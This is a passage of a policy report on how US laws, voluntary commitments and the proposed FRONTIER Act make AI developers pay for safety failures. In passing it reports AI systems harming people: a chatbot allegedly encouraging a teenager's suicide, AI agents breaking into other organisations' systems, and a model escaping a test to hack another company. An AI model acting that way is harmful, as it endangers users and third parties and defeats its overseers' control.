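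Families can also sue without SB 243. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, before the law existed. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and they are suing under ordinary rules such as negligence and product liability. In a similar case today, SB 243 could simplify a family's argument if the operator had no protocol. The family would have to prove only that the protocol was missing and that this led to the injury, not what a careful company would have done.

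In September 2026 Newsom signed further bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). The new laws penalize technology companies for harm to children, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media, AI* (2026).

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires suicide protocols and annual reports. Its reports could reveal more than California's. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the reports must include any metrics he considers necessary to judge whether the safeguards work. He could therefore require operators to measure how often their chatbots fail to detect that a user is in danger.

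### Cure periods, safe harbours and private suits

A cure period suits breaches that a company can undo. For example, a rejected applicant can still use a late explanation to ask for a human review. But the company risks little by waiting for a notice before it complies, especially if few of the people affected know enough to complain. An applicant is unlikely to write to the attorney general, for instance, if she never learns that software ranked her.

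A cure period suits a suicide protocol much less well, because a company cannot cure a death and 60 days is a long time to leave a dangerous chatbot running. Colorado's act partly allows for this, because the state's attorney general decides whether a cure is possible. Texas makes its attorney general wait 60 days even when a cure is impossible, although the penalty for an uncurable violation is then at least $80,000.

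A private right to sue doesn't depend on an attorney general's budget or priorities, which is a considerable advantage over a law with less than half of one full-time position to enforce it. It also gives companies a reason to prevent harm, since SB 243 offers them no chance to correct a breach and avoid paying. The injury requirement answers much of the usual objection that lawyers will use fixed sums to extract settlements over harmless violations. But it also leaves almost no one able to enforce the annual reporting requirement, so the state would have to rely on a general law such as the Unfair Competition Law.

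Unlike the other two devices, safe harbours can reward safety testing directly. This works only if the law penalizes the failures that tests find and the company acts on the results. Texas penalizes those failures only in rare cases and doesn't require companies to act on what they find. A stronger law would penalize foreseeable harm and protect a company only if it had tested its system, fixed the fault promptly and warned its customers.

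## When breaking a voluntary promise costs money

AI developers have made many safety promises that no statute requires. The best known are the commitments that leading companies gave the White House in 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, and the companies' own safety frameworks. None of these promises themselves set a penalty for breaking them. But a company that breaks one may also violate a law against misleading customers or investors, or breach a contract with a buyer, and either can cost it money.

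### Where the promises stand

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have staff and outsiders red-team their models, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what the models can and cannot do.

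*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the commitments remained in place after the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. But the companies intended to follow them only until regulations on the same issues came into force, so a developer could argue that California's and the EU's laws have now replaced them.

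Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had met each one by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The companies had not promised to publish details of their security, so a zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. An enforcer would need the company's internal records to show a breach.

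In March 2025 Anthropic removed the 2023 White House commitments from its website, though its co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). In July 2026 Anthropic updated a page that matches its safety practices to its voluntary commitments. The page cites the Seoul commitments under several safety topics but does not cite the White House commitments.

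In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai, signed the Seoul commitments and promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*). They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. The British government added further signatories to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in February 2025.

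At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Companies can also rewrite their own frameworks. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 and substantially rewrote it in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason was that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down while others did not. The post *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and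 Google DeepMind all now lack a robust commitment not to release models they consider highly dangerous.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* also accused Anthropic of breaking the policy by releasing Claude 4 Opus without meeting a requirement it had promised in 2023. Obsolete later clarified that the company had discussed changes to this requirement in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from Anthropic's website. It is hard to make a legal case for deception over a promise that a company has openly changed, even if few customers would open the file.

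Anthropic now uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's SB 53, which makes that framework binding. It describes its separate Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, but a false claim about following that policy could still count as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk under SB 53.

### What an enforcer has to prove

Apart from laws like SB 53, four bodies of law can make breaking a voluntary promise cost money. The table shows what each requires besides a false statement or a broken promise.

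| Route | What else the enforcer must prove | Does anyone have to suffer harm? | Can a first breach cost money? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal law against deception | The claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | No | Usually not |
| State consumer-protection law, as in Florida | Much the same, and that the company knew or should have known | Not for the state's penalties | Yes |
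| Securities law, for a prospectus | The statement would have mattered to a reasonable investor | Yes, the shares must have lost value | Yes |
| Securities law, for other statements to investors | The same, plus intent or recklessness and reliance by the investors | Yes, a loss that the statement caused | Yes |
| Contract | The promise is a term of the contract | Usually | Yes |

The securities rows cover lawsuits by investors, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also seek a civil penalty for a first violation, without proving reliance or loss. In 2024, two investment advisers paid the SEC a total of $400,000 under a related law for false claims about their use of AI.

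### Federal law: an order first, then penalties

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone.

Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* argues that the FTC can enforce the White House commitments under this section. Senior officials of the first seven companies publicly affirmed the commitments, and several companies repeated them on their websites. The law firm notes that the FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programmes, such as Privacy Shield, which governed transfers of personal data from Europe. The FTC has also warned AI companies that they must keep commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to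 MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*.

A privacy promise plausibly affects a customer's decision to buy because it protects that customer. The comparison with AI safety is imperfect because a promise to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons mostly protects strangers. The FTC would have to show that customers care about such tests, which is easier if the developer used them to sell the product.

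Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release, and then releases one that no outsider has tested. An FTC case would usually go like this:

1. The FTC investigates and, if it has reason to believe the advertisement was deceptive, issues a complaint.
2. The developer settles, or contests the complaint before an administrative judge and then the Commission itself. It can appeal to a federal court.
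3. If the FTC wins or the developer settles, the result is an order not to make such claims again. These orders typically last 20 years.
4. If the developer breaks the final order, the government can sue it for civil penalties.

A developer usually owes no penalty for its first false advertisement, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit confirms. In practice, federal law treats a voluntary promise much like a duty imposed by an order.

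The maximum penalty for breaking an order is $53,088 per violation (eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*). This amount dates from January 2025 and normally rises every year, but agencies had no cost-of-living adjustment to apply for 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Each day of a continuing failure to obey counts as a separate violation, so if the developer put the false claim back on its website for 100 days, it could owe about $5.3 million.

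This sequence has two exceptions, according to Mondaq. A company can owe penalties for a first breach if it knowingly breaks a specific FTC rule, but no such rule deals with AI safety promises. It can also owe them for conduct that the FTC has already condemned in an order against another party, if it knew the conduct was unlawful. The FTC sends companies formal notices to establish that knowledge, according to Crowell & Moring's *How Much Could Violating a FTC Rule Cost You "$50,120 Per Violation"?*. The earlier order can't be a settlement, and most FTC cases about AI end in settlements, so the FTC has few AI orders to cite.

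The FTC used to go straight to federal court to recover consumers' money, until the Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management* (2021). It can still negotiate a payment. DoNotPay, which sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", had not tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. According to JD Supra's *The FTC Announces New Enforcement Actions Against Certain Businesses*, the company agreed to pay $193,000 and tell customers about the service's limits. The case concerned quality, not safety, but the FTC could bring a similar case against a developer that advertises safety tests it never ran.

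The FTC's interest in AI has narrowed since then. It set aside its order against the AI writing service Rytr but promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do (Mondaq). Holland & Knight (2026) find that it now concentrates on concrete misrepresentations. A false claim about testing would still count as one. But the FTC has announced no case over the White House commitments, more than three years after Kelley Drye predicted that it would probably find ways to enforce them.

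### Promises too vague to break

A November 2026 ruling shows that a numerical promise is easier to sue over than a vague one. Customers sued Anthropic over its advertisements for Claude Max, a subscription that promised "5x or 20x more usage". Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a federal magistrate judge found the advertising "plausibly misleading". The judge let those claims proceed and dismissed others (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*). A court can measure how much usage a customer received but not whether a company is "responsible", and American courts generally treat such words as opinion or sales talk.

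The table applies the same test to some common safety promises.

| Promise | Source | Could a court tell whether the company broke it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-team models internally and externally | White House | Yes, if there was no external testing at all. Hardly, if the testing was merely thin |
| Report publicly on capabilities and limitations | White House | Yes, if there is no report |
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul | Yes |
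| Let only relevant staff access model weights | White House | Yes, with access to internal records |
| Keep risks below the company's own thresholds | Seoul | Only if the company set measurable thresholds |
| Empower trust and safety teams | White House | Almost never |
| "Commitment to artificial intelligence safety and responsibility" | Anthropic's prospectus | No |

Under section 5, the FTC considers the overall impression a statement gives an ordinary consumer, including what it implies, so vague wording doesn't always protect a company. A web page that describes a team of outside testers at length may imply that they tested the current model, even if no sentence claims it. But the company can easily remove that implication by adding a sentence. The International Center for Law & Economics examined what major AI providers tell their users and concluded that the FTC may have no viable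 case under its proposed policy on AI systems that steer users without their knowledge. Careful drafting could defeat many cases about safety claims in the same way.

### State laws can penalize a first breach

The states have consumer-protection laws very similar to section 5, and many let an attorney general collect penalties without a prior order. These laws come close to making safety promises enforceable by fine, though the penalty is for the deception rather than for skipping a promised test.

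On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

OpenAI can argue that "safe" is too vague for anyone to take as a guarantee. But Florida claims that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings, as the Associated Press (2026) reports. If the state can prove that, it doesn't need a precise promise, because a company misleads people when it calls its product safe while hiding evidence of serious danger. Such evidence would also help Florida show that the violation was wilful, which is an extra condition for penalties there. A violation is wilful if the company knew or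 should have known its conduct was deceptive (OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*).

The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. The trial court had counted each misleading communication, including brochures, as a separate violation. A false safety claim on a popular chatbot's sign-up page could reach far more people than those brochures did, so a state could in theory seek more for it than for failing to follow a framework under SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

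Private groups can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, but only public prosecutors can collect its penalties. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies after AI agents repeatedly broke into other organisations' systems. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) therefore seeks a court order and no money. The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, which is an obstacle for groups that were not hacked.

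### Promises to investors

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, so its safety statements now also go to public shareholders. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement filed with the SEC, which included the prospectus, contained a materially false statement or a misleading omission. They don't have to show that the company intended to deceive them, and they normally don't have to show that they read the document. The State of AI observes that talking about existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic until it had to do so in a prospectus.

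The Associated Press reported at the time of Anthropic's listing that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If a false statement about safety came to light and the price fell to $73, buyers who had kept their shares could together claim up to $9.8 billion. Anthropic would owe less if it proved that part of the fall had other causes.

Much of the safety language in the prospectus is too general to support such a claim. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents the company's legal structure as consistent with its commitment to safety and responsibility, which a court would almost certainly treat as an aspiration. An amendment of 2 November contains a statement that is easier to check. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in the amendment that it "may imminently meet" a threshold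 in its Responsible Scaling Policy for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Crossing the threshold brings extra safety rules, so an investor has reason to care about it.

The word "may" would have been risky if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company because it had described security problems as only possible when it allegedly knew of one. In a further amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Liability under Section 11 depends on the registration statement as it stood when it took effect, so the earlier wording can hardly support a claim now.

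Securities law gives companies more reason to warn investors about risks than to make promises about them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned in its filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might operate outside its controls. Investors can't easily accuse the company of hiding a danger it disclosed. They also have no claim merely because it tests too little, unless it misled them about its testing.

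Developers that are not listed on a stock exchange face a weaker version of these rules. Investors who buy their shares privately can sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5 if the developer misleads them, but they have to prove that it did so intentionally or recklessly.

### Promises written into contracts

A customer can make a voluntary promise binding by writing it into a contract. A hospital could require a developer to follow the developer's own published safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours and pay a fixed sum for each late report. To collect that sum, the hospital would have to prove only that the contract contained the promise and that the developer broke it. For a promise with no fixed sum attached, the hospital would also have to prove its loss, which is difficult if the developer skipped a safety test and nothing went wrong. It could still cancel the contract if the breach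 was serious enough.

Breaking even a vague promise can cost money if the contract defines what the promise requires. Anthropic's contracts with suppliers that store or process its data, for example, require a documented security programme and independent audits. Customers could demand similar terms from Anthropic, but such contracts are rarely public, so it is hard to know how many do.

A developer with government contracts also risks liability under the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim, provided the false statement mattered to the government's decision to pay. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. A developer that certified safety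 tests it had never run would risk a similar case.

Buyers can also use contracts to weaken safety promises. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides are still disputing the label in court. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that the dispute may lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. Anthropic lost business because it kept a restriction, so procurement helps safety only when the buyer wants the promise kept.

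### Does enforcement punish those who promise most?

A developer that promises four weeks of outside testing but delivers three may face a lawsuit, while a rival that promised and tested nothing has made no false statement. Critics of enforcement can fairly say that this penalizes the more careful company and encourages the whole industry to promise less. One sign that companies are already being cautious is Anthropic's S-1, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads as playing down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Anthropic's change to its pause commitment is weaker evidence, because the company attributed it to competition, not lawsuits.

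These laws penalize developers whose conduct doesn't match their promises. A careful developer that tested for only three weeks can avoid liability by telling customers so before they rely on its promise. If nobody enforces promises, a careless developer can publish the same promise and win the same customers at lower cost, so the careful developer earns nothing by spending more on tests.

Enforcing voluntary promises is fair to the companies that make them, but it doesn't stop companies from promising less. Privacy Shield suggests that a practical benefit might. More than 5,000 companies had joined it by 2020, even though the FTC could act against them for breaking its rules, because membership gave them a legal way to bring personal data from Europe to the United States. AI developers that make precise safety promises get little in return beyond a better reputation. Governments and large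 customers could change that by buying only from developers that make such promises.

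## The proposed federal law and the future of state fines

The US Constitution lets Congress override state laws, a power called preemption. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would override some state AI laws. The bill would also create federal safety duties with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Congress has not passed it.

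### How preemption affects a fine

A state can't penalize someone for breaching a duty it has no power to impose. If Congress barred states from requiring incident reports, California's penalty for failing to file one would remain in state law, but the attorney general couldn't collect it.

Congress can write a clause listing what states may not do. Even without one, courts set aside a state rule if a company can't obey both that rule and federal law, or if the rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. A federal law can also let states demand more than it does (a floor) or bar them from doing so (a ceiling).

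### What the FRONTIER Act would penalize

The House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws but divides frontier developers differently. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

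| Duty | Who owes it | Section | Maximum penalty | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Every frontier developer | 4(d) | $1 million a day | Directly fineable |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Every frontier developer | 4(h) | $1 million a day | Directly fineable |
| Publish and follow a framework | Large | 4(a) | $1 million a day | Directly fineable |
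| Test models for dangerous abilities | Large | 4(a), if the framework promises it | $1 million a day | Indirectly fineable |
| Have a yearly audit of compliance with the framework | Large | 4(c) | $1 million a day | Directly fineable |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Large | 4(g)(2) | $1 million a day | Directly fineable |
| File a disclosure statement | Large | 4(k) | $10,000 a day | Directly fineable |
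| Hire a licensed verifier and give it access | Very large | 5(b) and (e) | $1 million a day | Directly fineable |
| Keep assessment records for five years | Very large | 5(l) | None | Declaratory |

Small developers would lose the exemption they have under the state laws. Section 4(j) penalizes any "frontier developer that violates this section", so a start-up with no revenue could owe $1 million a day for hiding an incident.

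The bill also covers more incidents. A loss of control or a theft of model weights would count even if nobody was hurt. Suppose a model escapes from a test and hacks another company, as OpenAI's did in 2026. The developer realises this on 2 March but reports it only on 1 June, 88 days after the deadline. It could owe up to $88 million for an incident that the state laws might not have required it to report.

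The bill is narrower than California's law on false statements because it penalizes them only in particular documents. It would not penalize a false claim in a press release, for example. A false statement in a transparency report is penalized only if the developer knew it was false. The bill doesn't require such knowledge for disclosure statements or for the reports that very large developers must file after an outside assessment of their safeguards.

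Like the state laws, the bill doesn't prescribe a test. But it requires a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could include testing. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, frameworks must conform to these requirements. But section 4(a) doesn't mention them, and the penalty covers only breaches of section 4. A developer whose framework met section 4(a) but not the Under Secretary's requirements could argue that it owed no penalty.

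### Verifiers without the power to insist

The bill's most ambitious duty would require very large developers to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months and would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, whereas the auditor that Illinois requires only checks whether a company keeps its promises.

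If the verifier recommends a fix, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do. It can be penalized for not answering, but the penalty clause doesn't list a failure to carry out the fix. A developer could reply that it planned to do nothing. The verifier would then give it a signed opinion that this was inadequate, which the developer would have to send to the Under Secretary. The Attorney General could argue that section 5(b) imposes a duty to act because it mentions "corrective action obligations", but the section doesn't specify what these are.

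The clause also seems to contain a drafting error. It penalizes developers for violating section 5(k), which only lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports and imposes no duties on developers. The drafters probably meant section 5(l), which covers record-keeping.

The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take on work. If the office never licensed any, the duty and its penalty would never take effect. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill does little to establish the office. The bill creates the Under Secretary's post in a definition and provides no budget apart from fees that cover the cost of registration.

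### Orders to stop a dangerous model

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has four steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
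2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings, for 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

Anyone bound by an order who violates it would owe up to $10 million per violation per day. A company that ignored a provisional order for all 45 days could owe $450 million. Because some developers could afford that, the threat of prison matters too: a person who wilfully violated an order, or directed someone else to, could be imprisoned for up to 10 years. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by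 releasing a lightly altered copy.

Obeying an emergency order is an order-backed duty, so a developer that released a very dangerous model would owe a penalty under section 8 only for continuing after the order, not for the release itself.

The power may be wider than its name suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable chance of mass harm. Under a literal reading, a model that might help someone build a weapon in five years presents such a risk today. A developer would argue that "imminent" must mean that the harm is close, and a court might well agree. But before the final order, a court could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds, so the developer would have to obey in the meantime or risk the penalties.

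### Would existing state fines survive?

Section 9(b) bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. Whether state fines survive depends on the meaning of "new", which the bill doesn't define.

If "new" means created after the federal law, the existing duties in California, New York and Illinois would remain in force with their penalties, and the law would bar only duties added later. California then could not add the outside auditors in its proposed Assure Act, nor could New York's AI office require extra reports. If "new" means additional to the federal duties, a state could enforce only rules that Congress had also imposed. Illinois's audit requirement might survive because the federal bill contains a similar one, but a duty to report to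 a state agency might not.

Trahan's office evidently intends the clause to preempt the existing state laws. Its summary describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names all three. But a sponsor's summary isn't law, and in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court held that judges should focus on the plain wording of an express preemption clause. Congress could leave out the word "new" if it wanted to displace every state duty in these areas. The text therefore favours the survival of existing fines, though not clearly enough for a state to rely on it. Every developer sued under SB 53 would raise the point, and adding a date to the clause would settle the question.

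Even if the sponsors' reading prevailed, some state penalties would probably remain. The three areas of disclosure, auditing and reporting don't include a developer's duty to follow its own framework. Under the bill's text, California could therefore keep penalizing a developer that skipped a promised test. New York could even revive its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, although a developer would argue that this obstructs the federal scheme. The bill also preserves general consumer-protection law and rules protecting minors. Colorado's rules on automated decisions and California's right to sue over chatbots don't concern catastrophic risk, so they would survive too.

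The sponsors' reading would create two gaps:

- **Timing.** Section 9 has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. The federal framework and audit duties would start a year later at the earliest, and the government would have up to 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. Developers could go for months without a fineable duty to report an incident to any regulator.
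- **Coverage.** The bar protects everyone who builds or owns an AI model, but the federal duties bind only frontier developers. If a dangerous model needed less than 10^26 operations to train, states could not require its maker to report incidents, and neither would the federal law. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it.

### State enforcement of federal duties

In return, a state attorney general who opts in could sue for the federal penalties, which are much larger than the state ones for any breach that lasts more than a few days. Enforcement would then depend less on whether the federal government chose to act.

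The protection is incomplete. If the federal Attorney General and a state sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait, and a federal settlement could end it. An administration friendly to a developer could sue first and settle cheaply.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump has tried to restrain state AI laws without waiting for Congress. He signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the order directed the White House science office to recommend a preemption law. The order can't override state laws by itself, so he also directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considers onerous.

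The order also asked agencies to consider giving certain grants only to states that promise not to enforce such laws while they receive the money. A state that accepted could keep its penalty clause but would have to stop using it. States have a good argument against these conditions, because Congress controls federal spending and did not mention AI laws when it funded the broadband programme in 2021.

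The lawsuits face obstacles too. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) would weaken any argument that a state may not burden business across the country, because the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of certain pork even though farmers in other states produced most of it. Free speech may be a better argument against transparency duties. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate hate speech and other contested content. SB 53 should be easier to defend because a summary of test results is more factual than those reports.

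The clearest result so far is in Colorado, where the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit and the state agreed to postpone enforcement. The department was only partly responsible, since xAI sued first and the legislature had already delayed the law once. The order did not stop state laws on frontier AI. New York signed its amended law in March 2026, Illinois followed in July, and California sued OpenAI in November.

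In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but preserve some state authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

### Rival bills and the case for each

Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, was broader than their current bill. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three frontier laws. The sponsors narrowed the ban on state laws after seven weeks of criticism (Capitol Releases carries their account), but they also removed the three-year limit, so the ban would be permanent.

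The change won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is more critical.

Three other proposals compete with the bill:

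- **The SAFE AI Act.** Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November. It includes frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers, and states could adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).
- **A Senate draft.** In September, negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
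- **The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.** This bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. The version introduced in 2025 set a penalty of at least $1 million a day, so it would make testing itself a directly fineable duty.

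Supporters of a single standard say that developers need one set of rules. Representative Scott Peters contrasts uniform standards with "a fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. So far, only three states have frontier safety laws, and these copy much of one another's text. The argument for a single standard would be stronger if thirty states had different reporting deadlines and definitions, but a federal law passed now would prevent that.

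Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Republican from Utah, wants to leave room for her state's own safeguards. Their best argument is that states have acted while Congress has not. If the federal definition of an incident proved too narrow, a state could correct it within a year under the SAFE AI Act, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the correction would have to wait for Congress. Developers would face less uniform rules under the SAFE AI Act, but Congress could reduce this problem by letting one federal report satisfy every state that asks for the same information.

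In September, Trahan, Obernolte, Beyer and Jacobs, the members behind these House bills, were among ten representatives who urged House leaders to act before "true catastrophes occur" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July and lists no later action as of September.

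The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). President Trump could still veto a bill that left the states free to go further. Unless Congress acts within weeks, the New York and Illinois penalties will take effect on 1 January as planned.

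## Whether the penalties change what developers do

A fine deters a company from breaking a rule only if the company expects the breach to cost more than it gains. Economists usually express this as an inequality, following Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*. A breach doesn't pay if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that an authority detects the breach and collects a fine, F is the size of the fine, and G is the company's gain from the breach.

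### What the fines mean for a $50 billion company

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue has promised in its framework to run a safety test. Running the test would delay a launch by two weeks, so the company would make $40 million more in profit by skipping it.

California can seek at most $1 million for one violation, which is 0.002% of the company's revenue. The company would save money by skipping the test even if the attorney general were certain to win.

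The EU could fine the same company up to 3% of its turnover, or $1.5 billion, for not evaluating its model properly. A 2.7% chance of paying that much would cancel the gain from skipping the test. But authorities rarely impose the maximum. As of the end of 2025, the largest fine under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, was the €1.2 billion Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023, about a quarter of the law's maximum of 4% of turnover. If the company expected to be fined a quarter of its own maximum, or $375 million, it would have to believe the chance of paying was about 11% for the test to be worth running.

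California's figure depends on how a court counts violations:

| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The skipped test | 1 | $1 million | 0.002% |
| The skipped test, a false claim that it took place, and the noncompliant report | 3 | $3 million | 0.006% |
| Each day of a year in which the untested model is on sale | 365 | $365 million | 0.73% |

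Of these ways to count violations, only counting each day makes the breach unprofitable, starting on the 41st day. A court may well refuse to count by day, because SB 53 doesn't mention days, whereas the proposed FRONTIER Act does. Counting each model separately wouldn't make the breach unprofitable, because a company that skips the test for ten models risks ten times the penalty but also avoids ten delays. If a court counted every reader of a false safety claim as a separate violation, as with the brochures in *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, the US Constitution's ban on excessive fines would limit the total.

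The contrast is just as large for real companies. Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 was running at nearly $20 billion a year, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. At that rate, it takes in $1 million every 26 minutes, and 3% of a year's revenue is $600 million. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025. It takes in $1 million in less than a minute and a half, and 3% of its yearly revenue is $12 billion.

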